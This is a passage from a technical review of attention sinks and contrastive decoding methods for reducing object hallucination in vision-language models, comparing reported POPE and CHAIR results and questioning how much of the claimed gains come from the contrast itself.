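Suppose a head mainly attends to colour words, and the current token can attend to five tokens, none of them a colour word. If all five have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.2, and the head adds the average of five irrelevant vectors to the current token. If one of them instead has a score of 5, its weight is about 148/152, or 97%, since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1. If the vector that the head computes from this token is close to zero, the head then adds almost nothing to the current token.

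Two papers tested this explanation by replacing softmax in text-only models. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained models of up to one billion parameters with sigmoid attention, in which the weights don't have to sum to one, and no sinks appeared. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trained small models on a task with a special trigger token. With softmax, nearly all attention at every position except the trigger went to the first token. With ReLU attention, whose weights also don't have to sum to one, the model did about as well and gave the first token almost no attention. These experiments show that softmax contributes to sinks, but they didn't examine hallucination.

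Sinks are also very common. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first token exceeded 30%. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens.

### Columns and summary tokens

In a vision-language model, attention sinks can also form in the middle of an answer. The attention map below uses invented numbers and covers the start of the sentence "A car is parked in the background." The second column shows the total attention to all image patches, and the fourth shows the attention to the full stop that ended the previous sentence.

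| | Image | Earlier words | "." | "A" | "car" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.10 | – | – |
| "car" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| "is" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The full stop has a high weight in every row, so all the later tokens draw on it. This column becomes visible only after the model has written several more words, and by then the model may already have mentioned the car.

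*OPERA* proposes that such tokens summarise what came before them. Earlier research on text-only models found that information from many words gathers in a few tokens in the first layers, and that later layers use those tokens to predict the next word. In a vision-language model, a full stop might therefore hold a compressed version of the image and the first sentence. But one vector can't hold everything in 576 image tokens, so the next sentence would start from an incomplete summary. If that summary includes a road but not whether anything is on it, the model would add cars because its language prior associates them with roads.

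The evidence in *OPERA* is correlational. Hallucinations often started within ten tokens of a column in the attention map, and on 5,000 MSCOCO images the CHAIR score rose with the number of summary tokens already in the text. Longer texts also contain more summary tokens, so the second result could be due to anything that makes later sentences less accurate.

Shukla and Kira (2026) report in *SAGE* that 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five tokens of a sink. They identified sinks from a fixed list of punctuation marks and connecting words such as "and". These tokens are so common that the figure may be close to chance. If one token in seven is on the list, then five of the six tokens between one sink and the next, or 83%, fall within five tokens of the first, hallucinated or not. Testing whether errors cluster near sinks requires comparing the 88.4% with the same percentage for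 correctly named objects.

The summary hypothesis also requires sinks to carry information, but under the off-switch explanation they carry almost none. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes both views as current in the field. Sinks at the first tokens of language models have vectors close to zero, and heads that attend to them produce very little. In some vision encoders, sinks gather information about the whole image. Punctuation in the middle of an answer could behave either way.

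### Two-part answers in the training data

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of hallucination in instruction tuning, the training stage in which models learn from example instructions and answers. They calculated CLIPScore, a measure of how well a text matches an image, for each sentence of the example answers in two datasets, LLaVA-Instruct-150k and ALLaVA-4V. A separate model, CLIP, turns the image and the text into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them.

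In both LLaVA-Instruct-150k and ALLaVA-4V, the score fell clearly after the first few sentences. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the first dataset from captions and object positions, and GPT-4V wrote those in the second. The answers tended to describe the image and then add something else. One describes children using laptops in a classroom, then comments on the "modern, technology-filled learning environment". Another describes a red vintage car, then the lettering on a banner behind it. A third explains that some zebras are in a zoo, then discusses what zoos are for. Wang and colleagues argue that training on such answers teaches models to keep writing beyond what they can perceive in the image.

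The models' own answers had the same two parts. When InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 described images from Visual Genome, CLIPScore fell after the early sentences under greedy decoding, sampling and beam search. Wang and colleagues located attention sinks by the columns they form in the attention map, and found that the average CLIPScore was lower after a sink than before it. In their account, the sink appears at the turning point between the two parts and supplies a partial summary of the image for later sentences.

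They also report that up to 73.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5's answers were tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation and articles. That share is less striking given that five of the eight tokens (63%) in "A car is parked in the background." are function words or punctuation. The internal vectors of sinks also resembled those of the image and prompt more closely than the vectors of other generated tokens did. This is the most relevant evidence for the summary hypothesis, although two vectors can be similar without one holding the details of the other.

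All these findings are correlations, and CLIPScore can drop without a hallucination. The caption may report the lettering on the banner accurately, but the lettering is a small part of the picture. The remark about the learning environment is an interpretation. Both would match the whole image less well than "children using laptops" does, without describing anything absent.

The link to the two datasets is also uncertain. MiniGPT-4 shows the same drop after sinks, but its training data isn't public, according to Wang and colleagues. They conclude that the problem extends across current instruction tuning, which would be true if MiniGPT-4's data had the same structure. But people also tend to describe the main subject of a picture before the background, so a model could learn this order from almost any descriptive text. Retraining the model without the second part of the training answers would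 show how much of the pattern comes from that part.

### Whether sinks cause the errors

Sinks also occur in correct text, since true sentences end in full stops too, and Gu and colleagues found first-token sinks even in random strings. A sink is therefore not enough to produce a hallucination, but it could make one more likely, for example if the summary it holds is poor.

Sinks also don't generally depend on instruction tuning. In text-only LLaMA2-7B, Gu and colleagues found first-token sinks in 92.5% of heads before chat tuning and 92.9% afterwards. In their training experiments, sinks emerged during pre-training. The sinks that Wang and colleagues study appear later in the text and may have another origin, so the two results don't directly conflict. Both types are called "sinks", but evidence about one may not apply to the other.

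Sentence position is a larger problem for the causal claim. The fifth sentence of a caption has more sinks before it than the first, but it also has more text before it, fewer obvious objects left to mention and more room for speculation. Any of these differences could explain why it contains more errors. A fairer test would compare sentences in the same position, about equally prominent objects, with and without a strong column before them.

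Some interventions target sinks, but they also change other things, so their results don't isolate the effect of attention. *OPERA*, which reduces hallucination, penalises words that continue a column, but it also uses beam search and sometimes goes back to choose again. The attack by Wang and colleagues, which increases hallucination, alters an image to strengthen sinks, but it also pushes the sink token's internal vector towards those of the image and prompt.

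Researchers have isolated the effect of attention sinks more successfully for those among the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues removed these sinks from four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The freed attention went mostly to a sink in the text. *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) presents a correction method and reports that masking image sinks in LLaVA-1.5, with the correction applied, changed the hallucination rate only from 45.63% to 45.58%. An equivalent test for punctuation would keep the text written so far, reduce attention to the full stop alone, and check whether "car" becomes less probable as the next word.

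## How contrastive decoding works

Contrastive decoding is meant to reduce hallucination without retraining the model. The model runs on the original image and again on a degraded input that should cause more hallucinations. The decoder then lowers the logits of words that score highly in the degraded run. If the model is just as likely to output "car" when the photograph is barely recognisable, the word probably comes from the language prior or from the rest of the scene.

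### A strong model against a weak one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the method for text-only models. They wanted to fix dull and incoherent writing, not hallucination. Greedy decoding and beam search tend to repeat themselves, while sampling tends to drift off topic, and small models have these faults more often than large ones. The researchers therefore compared a large model, OPT-13B, with a model about a hundred times smaller, OPT-125M. They called the large one the expert and the small one the amateur, and scored each candidate token by the difference between them:

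score(w) = log p_expert(w) − log p_amateur(w)

In one example, the text had already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the expert gave both words a high probability of coming next. The correct continuation, "1961", had a probability of only 0.1, but it scored much better because the amateur gave it an even lower probability. When human raters compared the coherence of continuations of news, Wikipedia and story texts, they preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as top-p sampling.

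Li and colleagues also noted that the amateur can be the same model given less context, such as only the last token of the text. The methods for vision-language models mostly follow this idea, running one model twice, once with its normal input and once with a degraded one.

### The same model with a spoiled image

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, applied the idea to images under the name VCD. The model receives the original image in the clean pass and a noisy copy in the distorted pass. The question and the text written so far are the same in both. For every candidate token, the program then computes:

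corrected logit = (1 + α) × clean logit − α × distorted logit

The corrected logit equals the clean logit plus α times the difference between the clean and distorted logits, as Wang and colleagues write it in their survey of decoding methods. The number α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the result is ordinary decoding, and if the noise changes none of the logits, the correction has no effect at any α.

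Suppose the frisbee photograph has a bench in the background but no car, and the model is about to name an object there. The logits below are invented, and α is set to 1.

| Next word | Clean logit | Distorted logit | Corrected logit | Clean probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 54.8% | 23.8% |
| bench | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| xylophone | −3.0 | −6.0 | 0.0 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

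The noise hides the bench, so its logit falls from 1.8 to 0.9. The logit of "car" rises, because the model relies more on what parks usually contain. With α = 1, the correction turns a lead of 0.2 for "car" into a lead of 1.1 for "bench". The lead of "bench" is 1.3α − 0.2, so any α above about 0.15 puts "bench" ahead.

The correction only works if the noise lowers the real object's logit more than the invented one's. If the noise had lowered "car" to 0.9 and left "bench" at 1.8, the corrected logits would be 3.1 and 1.8, and the hallucinated "car" would have become more likely.

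Leng and colleagues gave several reasons to expect the helpful case. As they added noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the models favoured "yellow" and "green". LLaVA-1.5's score on POPE also fell as the noise increased. On noisy MSCOCO images, the models more often hallucinated objects that are common in the dataset or often appear alongside the objects in the image. These results show that noise increases hallucination on average, but the formula applies to every word, including those for which the noise has the opposite effect.

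The method adds noise to the image in small steps. Each step multiplies the pixel values by √(1 − γ) and adds random noise with variance γ, so after T steps the original values are scaled by (1 − γ)^(T/2). With γ = 0.1, they are at 59% of their original strength after ten steps and 7% after fifty.

### The plausibility constraint

The correction also raised the probability of "xylophone" from 0.4% to 4.8%, although nothing in the image suggests one. The word's logit was very low in the clean pass but even lower in the distorted pass, and the formula raises a token's score when its clean logit is higher than its distorted one. With sampling, the model would therefore sometimes write "xylophone".

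Li and colleagues found an extreme case of this in text. The expert assigned the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the amateur's probability was nearly 40,000 times lower, so the token scored higher than any sensible word. Their score also failed on easy decisions. After "unic", both the expert and the amateur assign about 99% probability to "orn", so the difference between them is close to zero and worse continuations score higher.

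Their solution, which VCD adopts, is to discard every token that is too improbable in the clean pass. A token w stays only if:

p_clean(w) ≥ β × max p_clean(v), with the maximum taken over the whole vocabulary

In the example, "car" is the most probable token at 54.8%, so β = 0.1 sets the threshold at 5.5%. This keeps "car" and "bench" and removes "xylophone". The probabilities then become 25% for "car" and 75% for "bench". For "unicorn", only the correct ending passes the threshold, so the contrast can no longer cause an error.

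In logits, a token survives if its clean logit is within ln(1/β) of the highest one, which is 2.3 for β = 0.1. "Xylophone" is 5.0 below "car", so it is discarded. The constraint can't remove a hallucination that is likely in the clean pass, and it can remove a correct word. If the clean pass had given "bench" only 3%, the program would have discarded it before the distorted pass could help.

Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, tested how much VCD depends on the constraint. With sampling, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 84.9% of POPE's random questions correctly uncorrected and 87.7% with VCD. When they removed the constraint, VCD's accuracy fell to 83.3%. On the adversarial questions, the corresponding figures were 78.7%, 80.9% and 76.2%. The contrast on its own therefore made sampling less accurate on both sets of questions, and part of VCD's gain may come from the constraint,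 which makes sampling safer even without a distorted pass.

The constraint can change the output under greedy decoding, although Huo and colleagues state that it makes no difference there. If the distorted logit of "xylophone" had been −10, its corrected logit would have been 4.0, and greedy decoding without the constraint would have chosen it.

### Claimed gains for VCD

In 2023, Leng and colleagues reported higher scores on POPE for three models with about 7 billion parameters. They compared VCD with direct sampling and set α = 1 and β = 0.1. The results for the MSCOCO images are averages of five runs:

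| Model | POPE version | Accuracy, sampling | Accuracy, VCD | F1, sampling | F1, VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Random | 83.3% | 87.7% | 81.3% | 87.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Popular | 81.9% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Adversarial | 79.0% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| InstructBLIP | Random | 80.7% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 83.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Popular | 78.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 81.1% |
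| InstructBLIP | Adversarial | 75.8% | 79.6% | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| Qwen-VL | Random | 84.7% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen-VL | Popular | 84.1% | 87.1% | 82.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-VL | Adversarial | 82.3% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 83.9% |

The paper's largest gains were 5.8 points of accuracy and 7.4 points of F1, for Qwen-VL on the popular questions about GQA images.

Higher accuracy didn't always mean fewer invented objects. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that, on the 1,500 adversarial questions about absent objects, false "Yes" answers fell from about 410 to 304 for InstructBLIP, but rose from about 223 to 323 for LLaVA-1.5 and from about 121 to 203 for Qwen-VL. The last two models became more accurate because they recognised more of the objects that were present. Later tests, including those by Bendre and colleagues, cast doubt on how much of such gains comes from the contrast.

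VCD also raised all three models' total scores on the parts of MME, another yes-or-no benchmark, that test existence, number, position and colour. On position questions, however, only LLaVA-1.5 improved, and the other two models scored slightly lower. In a test on only 24 images, GPT-4V rated the accuracy of the models' free descriptions out of ten. With VCD, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 3.23 to 4.15, InstructBLIP from 3.84 to 4.23 and Qwen-VL from 4.76 to 6.69.

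### A misleading instruction

Adding noise is only one way to distort the input. M3ID, another early method, leaves the image out of the distorted pass, according to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). That pass then relies only on the language prior.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) kept the image and changed the instruction. In the distorted pass, their method, ICD, adds a sentence such as "You are a confused object detector" before the user's request. They designed it for models with a Q-Former that uses the instruction when extracting visual features, as InstructBLIP's does, so the misleading sentence can change the features that reach the language model. Given such an instruction, InstructBLIP was more likely to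 hallucinate common objects and objects that often appear together. Encouraging sentences also increased hallucination, though less, so the meaning of the added sentence can't fully explain the effect.

ICD uses a slightly different formula:

corrected logit = clean logit − λ × disturbed logit

For λ below 1, this is VCD's formula with α = λ / (1 − λ) and all logits multiplied by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, the three words in the example would get 0.8, 1.35 and 0.0, half their earlier corrected logits. Their order is the same, but their probabilities are closer together, as at a higher temperature. At λ = 1, "xylophone" would have the highest logit, 3.0, so ICD needs the plausibility constraint too.

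On the MSCOCO part of POPE, Wang and colleagues reported that their method was more accurate than VCD for both models they tested. InstructBLIP's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 86.4% on random questions and from 75.8% to 80.9% on adversarial ones. MiniGPT-4's rose from 67.0% to 73.5% on random questions and from 59.4% to 64.4% on adversarial ones. The starting figures for InstructBLIP match Leng and colleagues' results with direct sampling, so these are again gains over sampling, not VCD.

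### The image tokens that matter least

Huo and colleagues argue that noise and misleading instructions often fail to produce useful hallucinations. When they gave LLaVA-1.5 only the distorted inputs, its answers to yes-or-no questions were only slightly worse. In most cases the correct answer still had the highest logit, so subtracting the logits from the distorted inputs did little to help it. In open-ended descriptions, the model often refused to respond to the misleading instruction, and a refusal contains no invented objects to subtract.

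Their method, SID, builds the distorted pass inside the language model. The first layers process all the image tokens as usual. SID then measures how much attention the latest token pays to each image token, averaged over the heads, and keeps only the 10% with the lowest attention. Of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, about 58 remain after the third layer. When Huo and colleagues asked about a cup in the foreground, most of the remaining tokens came from the background. With only these tokens, the model answered about half of the yes-or-no questions correctly, no better than guessing.

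The selection changes with every word. If the model is about to name something behind the two men, the distorted pass loses the patches needed to check what is there but keeps enough of the scene to suggest a plausible object. Removing all the image tokens after the first layer worked less well, and Huo and colleagues think that the model then produces hallucinations unrelated to the image.

They also compared SID's subtraction with a simpler method, which kept the most attended image tokens and added the resulting logits to the clean ones. On random questions, with sampling, the two were almost equally accurate (88.9% for adding and 88.8% for SID). On adversarial questions, adding raised accuracy only from 78.7% to 79.4%, while SID raised it to 82.6%. This supports the idea that the distorted pass brings out objects associated with the scene, which are the objects that adversarial questions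 ask about.

SID's claimed gains depend on the baseline. Averaged over POPE's three image sources, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on random questions rose by 4.1 points over sampling but only 0.7 points over greedy decoding, to 89.5%. On adversarial questions, it rose by 6.5 points over sampling and 4.1 over greedy decoding. In captions for 500 MSCOCO images, the share with at least one invented object (CHAIRs) fell from 51.3% to 45.0% with sampling and from 49.6% to 44.2% with greedy decoding. For InstructBLIP, it fell from 54.6% to 42.3% with greedy decoding.

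### Different views of one image

*HALC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares cropped views of the image with each other. In its example, the model describes a photograph of a man holding a clock on a beach as a man holding a surfboard. The whole image contains a lot of beach, and a narrow crop around his hands might show too little to identify the clock. "Clock" becomes much more probable in a view between these two sizes.

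HALC looks for that view in several steps:

- When the model writes a word that could name an object, property or relation, a separate detector finds the region of the image that best matches the word. It usually finds one even for a hallucinated word.
- The program takes four views of increasing size around the region and runs the model on each.
- It selects the pairs of views whose word probabilities differ most and applies the contrastive formula to each pair in both directions, because it can't know which view is better.
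- Each direction proposes a word. BLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, compares the resulting captions with the whole photograph and the program keeps the best ones.

To see how much choosing the right view could help, Chen and colleagues searched exhaustively for the best view of the image for each hallucinated word in MME questions. On average, they found a view that corrected the error in more than 84.5% of cases, but HALC has to choose a view without knowing the answer.

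They reported that, compared with greedy decoding, CHAIRs fell from 20.8% to 13.8% for LLaVA-1.5, from 30.9% to 17.8% for MiniGPT-4 and from 23.2% to 17.3% for mPLUG-Owl2. The contrast may account for only part of the improvement, since the detector and BLIP both add information that the original model doesn't have. The LLaVA-1.5 figures can't be compared with those for SID. Both papers used the same prompt and greedy decoding, but their uncorrected scores were 20.8% and 49.6%, probably because they allowed captions of different lengths.

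### Coarse and fine images

*SECOND*, a method from 2025, contrasts several levels of detail. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SECOND*, start with a version of the image that is only 84 pixels wide for LLaVA-NeXT, and continue with 168, 336 and 672 pixels. At each stage after the first, they add only the patches in the regions that received the most attention so far. The share they add depends on how widely the attention is spread:

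share = (exp(λH) − 1) / (exp(λ) − 1)

H is the entropy of the attention, which is low if a few patches receive most of it and high if it is spread evenly. With λ = 1 and H = 0.5, the share is 38%. An uncertain model therefore gets more detail at the next stage. The final logits combine all four stages, with weights a, b and c between 0 and 1:

corrected logit = L₄ + a(L₄ − L₃) + b(L₃ − L₂) + c(L₂ − L₁)

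L₁ is a token's logit at the coarsest stage and L₄ is its logit at the finest. If the three weights all equal a, the middle terms cancel and leave L₄ + a(L₄ − L₁), which is the usual formula with the coarsest image used for the distorted pass. Unequal weights can emphasise a particular change, such as the one between the two finest stages, where a small bench might first become recognisable.

Park and colleagues reported these accuracies for the popular version of POPE on MSCOCO images:

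| Model | No correction | VCD | SECOND, patch selection only | SECOND with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna-7B) | 87.7% | 88.2% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B) | 88.3% | 87.4% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (Qwen2-0.5B) | 88.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Yi-VL-6B | 82.0% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 84.5% |

SECOND improved all the models except the smallest. For the first LLaVA-NeXT model, about half of the gain came from selecting patches and half from the contrast. The extra stages in the formula mattered less. On POPE, contrasting only the finest and coarsest stages matched the full formula's best F1 score of 89.2%, although the full formula did better on MMStar, a broader test of perception and reasoning. Park and colleagues chose the weights for each model, which could inflate the results, but for LLaVA-NeXT all 1,331 combinations they tried beat the uncorrected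 model.

### Hiding the main objects

Noise damages the whole picture equally. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) instead hides the parts most likely to contain objects. It finds them with DINO, a vision model that learned from unlabelled images and whose attention tends to settle on objects. The method fills the regions that receive the most attention with the image's average colour, then gives the result to the vision-language model as input for the distorted pass. In the frisbee photograph, it might cover the men and the frisbee. The logits of "men" and "frisbee" should then drop, while that of "car" should stay about the same because no visible car supported it.

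DINO doesn't take the question as input, so a bias in the vision-language model's attention can't affect the mask. But the mask may then miss the object the question is about. Chen and colleagues also warn that it can cover too much or too little of a cluttered scene.

The following accuracies, reported in February 2026, are for LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE with corrected labels for the MSCOCO images. AGLA, an earlier method, hides the parts of the image unrelated to the question and combines the model's output for this masked image with its output for the original.

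| POPE version | Regular decoding | VCD | AGLA | Object masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Popular | 80.8% | 83.0% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial | 77.4% | 79.4% | 81.2% | 81.9% |

For Qwen-VL, the gains over regular decoding were only about two points in each version. The size of the mask made little difference. The default mask covers 80% of the image, but reducing it to 20% lowered LLaVA-1.5's F1 on the MSCOCO questions by at most half a point. An 80% mask hides much more than the main objects in a photograph, so the results don't show that the method works because the mask aligns precisely with objects.

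### The cost of extra passes

In the text-only version, the amateur was so small that running it took little extra time. VCD and ICD run the full model twice for every token. Huo and colleagues measured the time LLaVA-1.5 7B needed for POPE's adversarial questions on one type of graphics processor, an NVIDIA V100:

| Method | Time | Compared with normal decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Normal decoding | 494 s | 1.0 |
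| SID | 668 s | 1.4 |
| VCD | 904 s | 1.8 |
| ICD | 974 s | 2.0 |

SID also needs a second pass, but most layers in that pass process only a tenth of the image tokens. Object masking needs the same two passes as VCD, plus one run of DINO per image. The program can store DINO's output and reuse it for other questions about the same image.

SECOND needs three extra passes per token for a model with four stages, though the coarser passes involve fewer patches. Adding a fifth stage made decoding take 1.4 times as long and raised F1 by only 0.1 points, so Park and colleagues stopped at four. HALC runs the model on four views for every word it checks and repeats this for each partial caption in its beam search. It also runs the detector and BLIP. Chen and colleagues hope that processing the views in parallel could limit the model's part of the running time to about twice the normal decoding time.

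## Does contrastive decoding reduce hallucination?

Researchers have mostly compared contrastive decoding with sampling, which is a weak baseline because it sometimes picks answers to which the model assigns a low probability. Two critical studies instead compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding and with controls that use no information from the image. Most of the advantage of VCD, which adds noise to the image, disappeared in these tests. The evidence on SID, which builds its distorted pass from the image tokens that receive the least attention, is more mixed.

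### More "Yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested LLaVA-1.5 7B using greedy decoding with and without VCD. On POPE's random questions about MSCOCO images, VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% and the share of "Yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%.

These figures are enough to work out how often the model said "Yes" about an absent object. Let T be the share of all questions that get a correct "Yes" and F the share that get a false one. Half of the questions concern absent objects, so a share of 0.5 − F gets a correct "No". This gives:

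accuracy = T + 0.5 − F

share of "Yes" = T + F

F = (share of "Yes" − accuracy + 0.5) / 2

F, the share of all questions given a false "Yes", is (0.392 − 0.871 + 0.5) / 2, or 1.05%, for greedy decoding and 3.9% for VCD. On 3,000 questions, VCD increased false "Yes" answers from about 32 to 117 and reduced false "No" answers from about 355 to 225, so accuracy rose even though object hallucination also increased.

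This exchange improves accuracy only if the model answers "Yes" too rarely without it. On adversarial questions about images from GQA, LLaVA-1.5 7B already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

To find the cause, Yin and colleagues looked at the answers from the distorted pass alone. On the random MSCOCO questions, the model said "Yes" only 28.2% of the time when the image was noisy, and its accuracy was 76.7%. By the formula above, false "Yes" answers fell to 0.75% of all questions. The noise made the model miss objects, not invent them. The falling POPE scores on noisy images that Leng and colleagues reported could have the same cause. (The corresponding figures for SID's distorted pass, 79.0% accuracy with 23.6% "Yes" answers, can't both be right. With so few "Yes" answers, accuracy on a balanced set can't exceed 73.6%.)

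Subtracting a pass that leans towards "No" pushes the result towards "Yes". On a yes-or-no question, only the margin matters, meaning the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No":

corrected margin = clean margin + α × (clean margin − distorted margin)

Suppose a photograph contains no dog, and the clean margin for "Is there a dog?" is −0.5, so the model correctly answers "No". Noise hides most of the scene and lowers the margin to −2.0. With α = 1, the corrected margin is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0, and the answer changes to a false "Yes".

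### Sham methods

Yin and colleagues then built two methods that cannot correct hallucinations. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding. The formula above gives the approximate numbers of false "Yes" answers per 3,000 questions.

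| Method | MSCOCO random: accuracy | MSCOCO random: false "Yes" | GQA adversarial: accuracy | GQA adversarial: false "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 32 | 80.9% | 347 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 117 | 78.0% | 530 |
| SID | 87.9% | 68 | 79.9% | 419 |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6% | 39 | 80.5% | 381 |
| Sham: close answers become "Yes" | 89.6% | 69 | 76.4% | 593 |

On the MSCOCO questions, changing close answers to "Yes" gave higher accuracy and fewer false "Yes" answers than VCD. On the GQA questions, all four methods did worse than greedy decoding.

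The shams don't always match VCD. With LLaVA-1.5 13B on adversarial questions about A-OKVQA images, they scored 74.7% and 74.8%, compared with 79.4% for VCD and 80.3% for greedy decoding. They also raised the share of "Yes" answers more, to about 67% and 68%, compared with 56% for VCD. The experiment shows that a gain in POPE accuracy is not evidence of better use of the image, but it doesn't prove that VCD only shifts answers towards "Yes".

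### The plausibility constraint by itself

VCD, ICD (which adds a misleading instruction) and SID also gain over sampling because they discard tokens that are too improbable in the clean pass. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B was asked "Is there a cell phone in the image?" and gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers "No", which is correct, but sampling answers "Yes" about once in 11 attempts. With the cutoff β set to 0.1, a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability, here 9.12%. "Yes" falls below that, so sampling with this cutoff always answers "No" too.

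With only two possible answers, this rule removes the less probable one whenever its probability is below 1/11. It leaves closer decisions alone, and an answer with a probability of 30% still comes up 30% of the time. The constraint should therefore move sampling only part of the way towards greedy decoding. The accuracies that Yin and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 7B on MSCOCO images bear this out:

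| POPE version | Sampling | Sampling with constraint | Sampling with VCD and constraint | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.6% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 87.1% |
| Popular | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.2% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 83.6% |

The constraint closes about half the gap between sampling and greedy decoding. It accounts for less than half of VCD's gain on random questions and for half on popular ones. On adversarial questions, adding the contrast makes the result worse. Yin and colleagues claim that the constraint explains nearly all the gains. Their results for popular and adversarial questions about GQA images fit this claim, but the first row here does not. The rest of the gain on random MSCOCO questions probably comes from the shift towards "Yes", since VCD raised the share of "Yes" answers from 39.8% to 46.4%, while the constraint left it unchanged.

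### Reading the answer at each layer

Yin and colleagues looked only at the final answers, but in July 2026 Bendre and colleagues examined LLaVA-1.5 7B layer by layer, using 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO images. They used a technique called the logit lens: after each layer, they took the vector at the last position of the prompt and converted it into logits with the matrix that the model normally uses only after its last layer. This gives a provisional margin between "Yes" and "No" at every layer. The clean margin minus the distorted one shows how strongly the contrast pushes towards "Yes" at that layer.

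They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's vector whether the object is present. The probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen present object higher than a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is chance. At layer 8 of 32, the AUC was 0.958. By layer 12, another probe predicted with an AUC of 0.970 which absent objects would get a false "Yes".

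VCD's push came later. On the questions with a false "Yes", it averaged 0.19 up to layer 12, peaked at 17.9 at layer 19 and ended at 3.3. Bendre and colleagues don't treat this delay as decisive, because each layer adds to the previous result and a late push can still use earlier information. Detecting information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it.

Their main test was whether the final push depends on the object being absent. They ranked all of the model's "Yes" answers by how strongly the contrast pushed each one away from "Yes". A useful correction would rank the false ones highest. The selectivity AUC in the table is the probability that a false "Yes" ranks above a correct one. The last column is again calculated from the accuracy and the share of "Yes" answers, except for greedy decoding. There, Bendre and colleagues counted 257 directly, and the formula gives the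 same number.

| Method | Selectivity AUC | Average push, false "Yes" | Average push, correct "Yes" | Accuracy | False "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | – | – | – | 85.5% | 257 |
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.0% | 592 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.0% | 223 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.9% | 378 |

VCD's score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55, so its correction may be unrelated to whether the object is there. It moved 96.5% of the false answers further towards "Yes", and raising α would only increase that shift. An insensitive test could also have produced a score near 0.5, so Bendre and colleagues tested an artificial correction built from the probe's predictions, which scored between 0.88 and 0.89.

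They also replaced the contrast with a constant, adding 0.84 to every margin whatever the image. This gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID, the best of the three methods. They chose 0.84 because it worked best on these same questions, which gives the constant a slight advantage. But replacing the amount by which VCD shifted each margin with the average shift needed no such choice, and it raised accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48%. The same replacement raised SID's accuracy from 85.89% to 86.43%. The variation in the shift from question to question, which should carry the information about the image, therefore made both methods less accurate.

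The analysis covers only one model and one benchmark, and its ranking leaves out every question the model answered with "No", where VCD and SID make most of their corrections. Bendre and colleagues call the relationship too weak to be useful, because whether an answer is false explains less than 3% of the variation in the push. But ICD and SID score clearly above chance, and that percentage would be small in any case, since only 7% of the "Yes" answers were false.

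The objection that the effect is small holds for ICD, where the average push on false and correct answers differs by only 0.11, compared with a typical margin of 3.16. For SID the difference is 1.5, which is large enough to matter. This might be because SID detects absent objects, or because the model is less sure of its false "Yes" answers. The second explanation is possible because the push equals the clean margin minus the distorted one, so an answer with a small clean margin tends to get a small push.

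### Captions and random noise

Bendre and colleagues also tested captions for 500 MSCOCO images. They used the prompt "Describe this image in detail." with a limit of 1,024 tokens. VCD and SID used sampling at a temperature of 1.0 with β = 0.1. The table shows CHAIRs, the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image.

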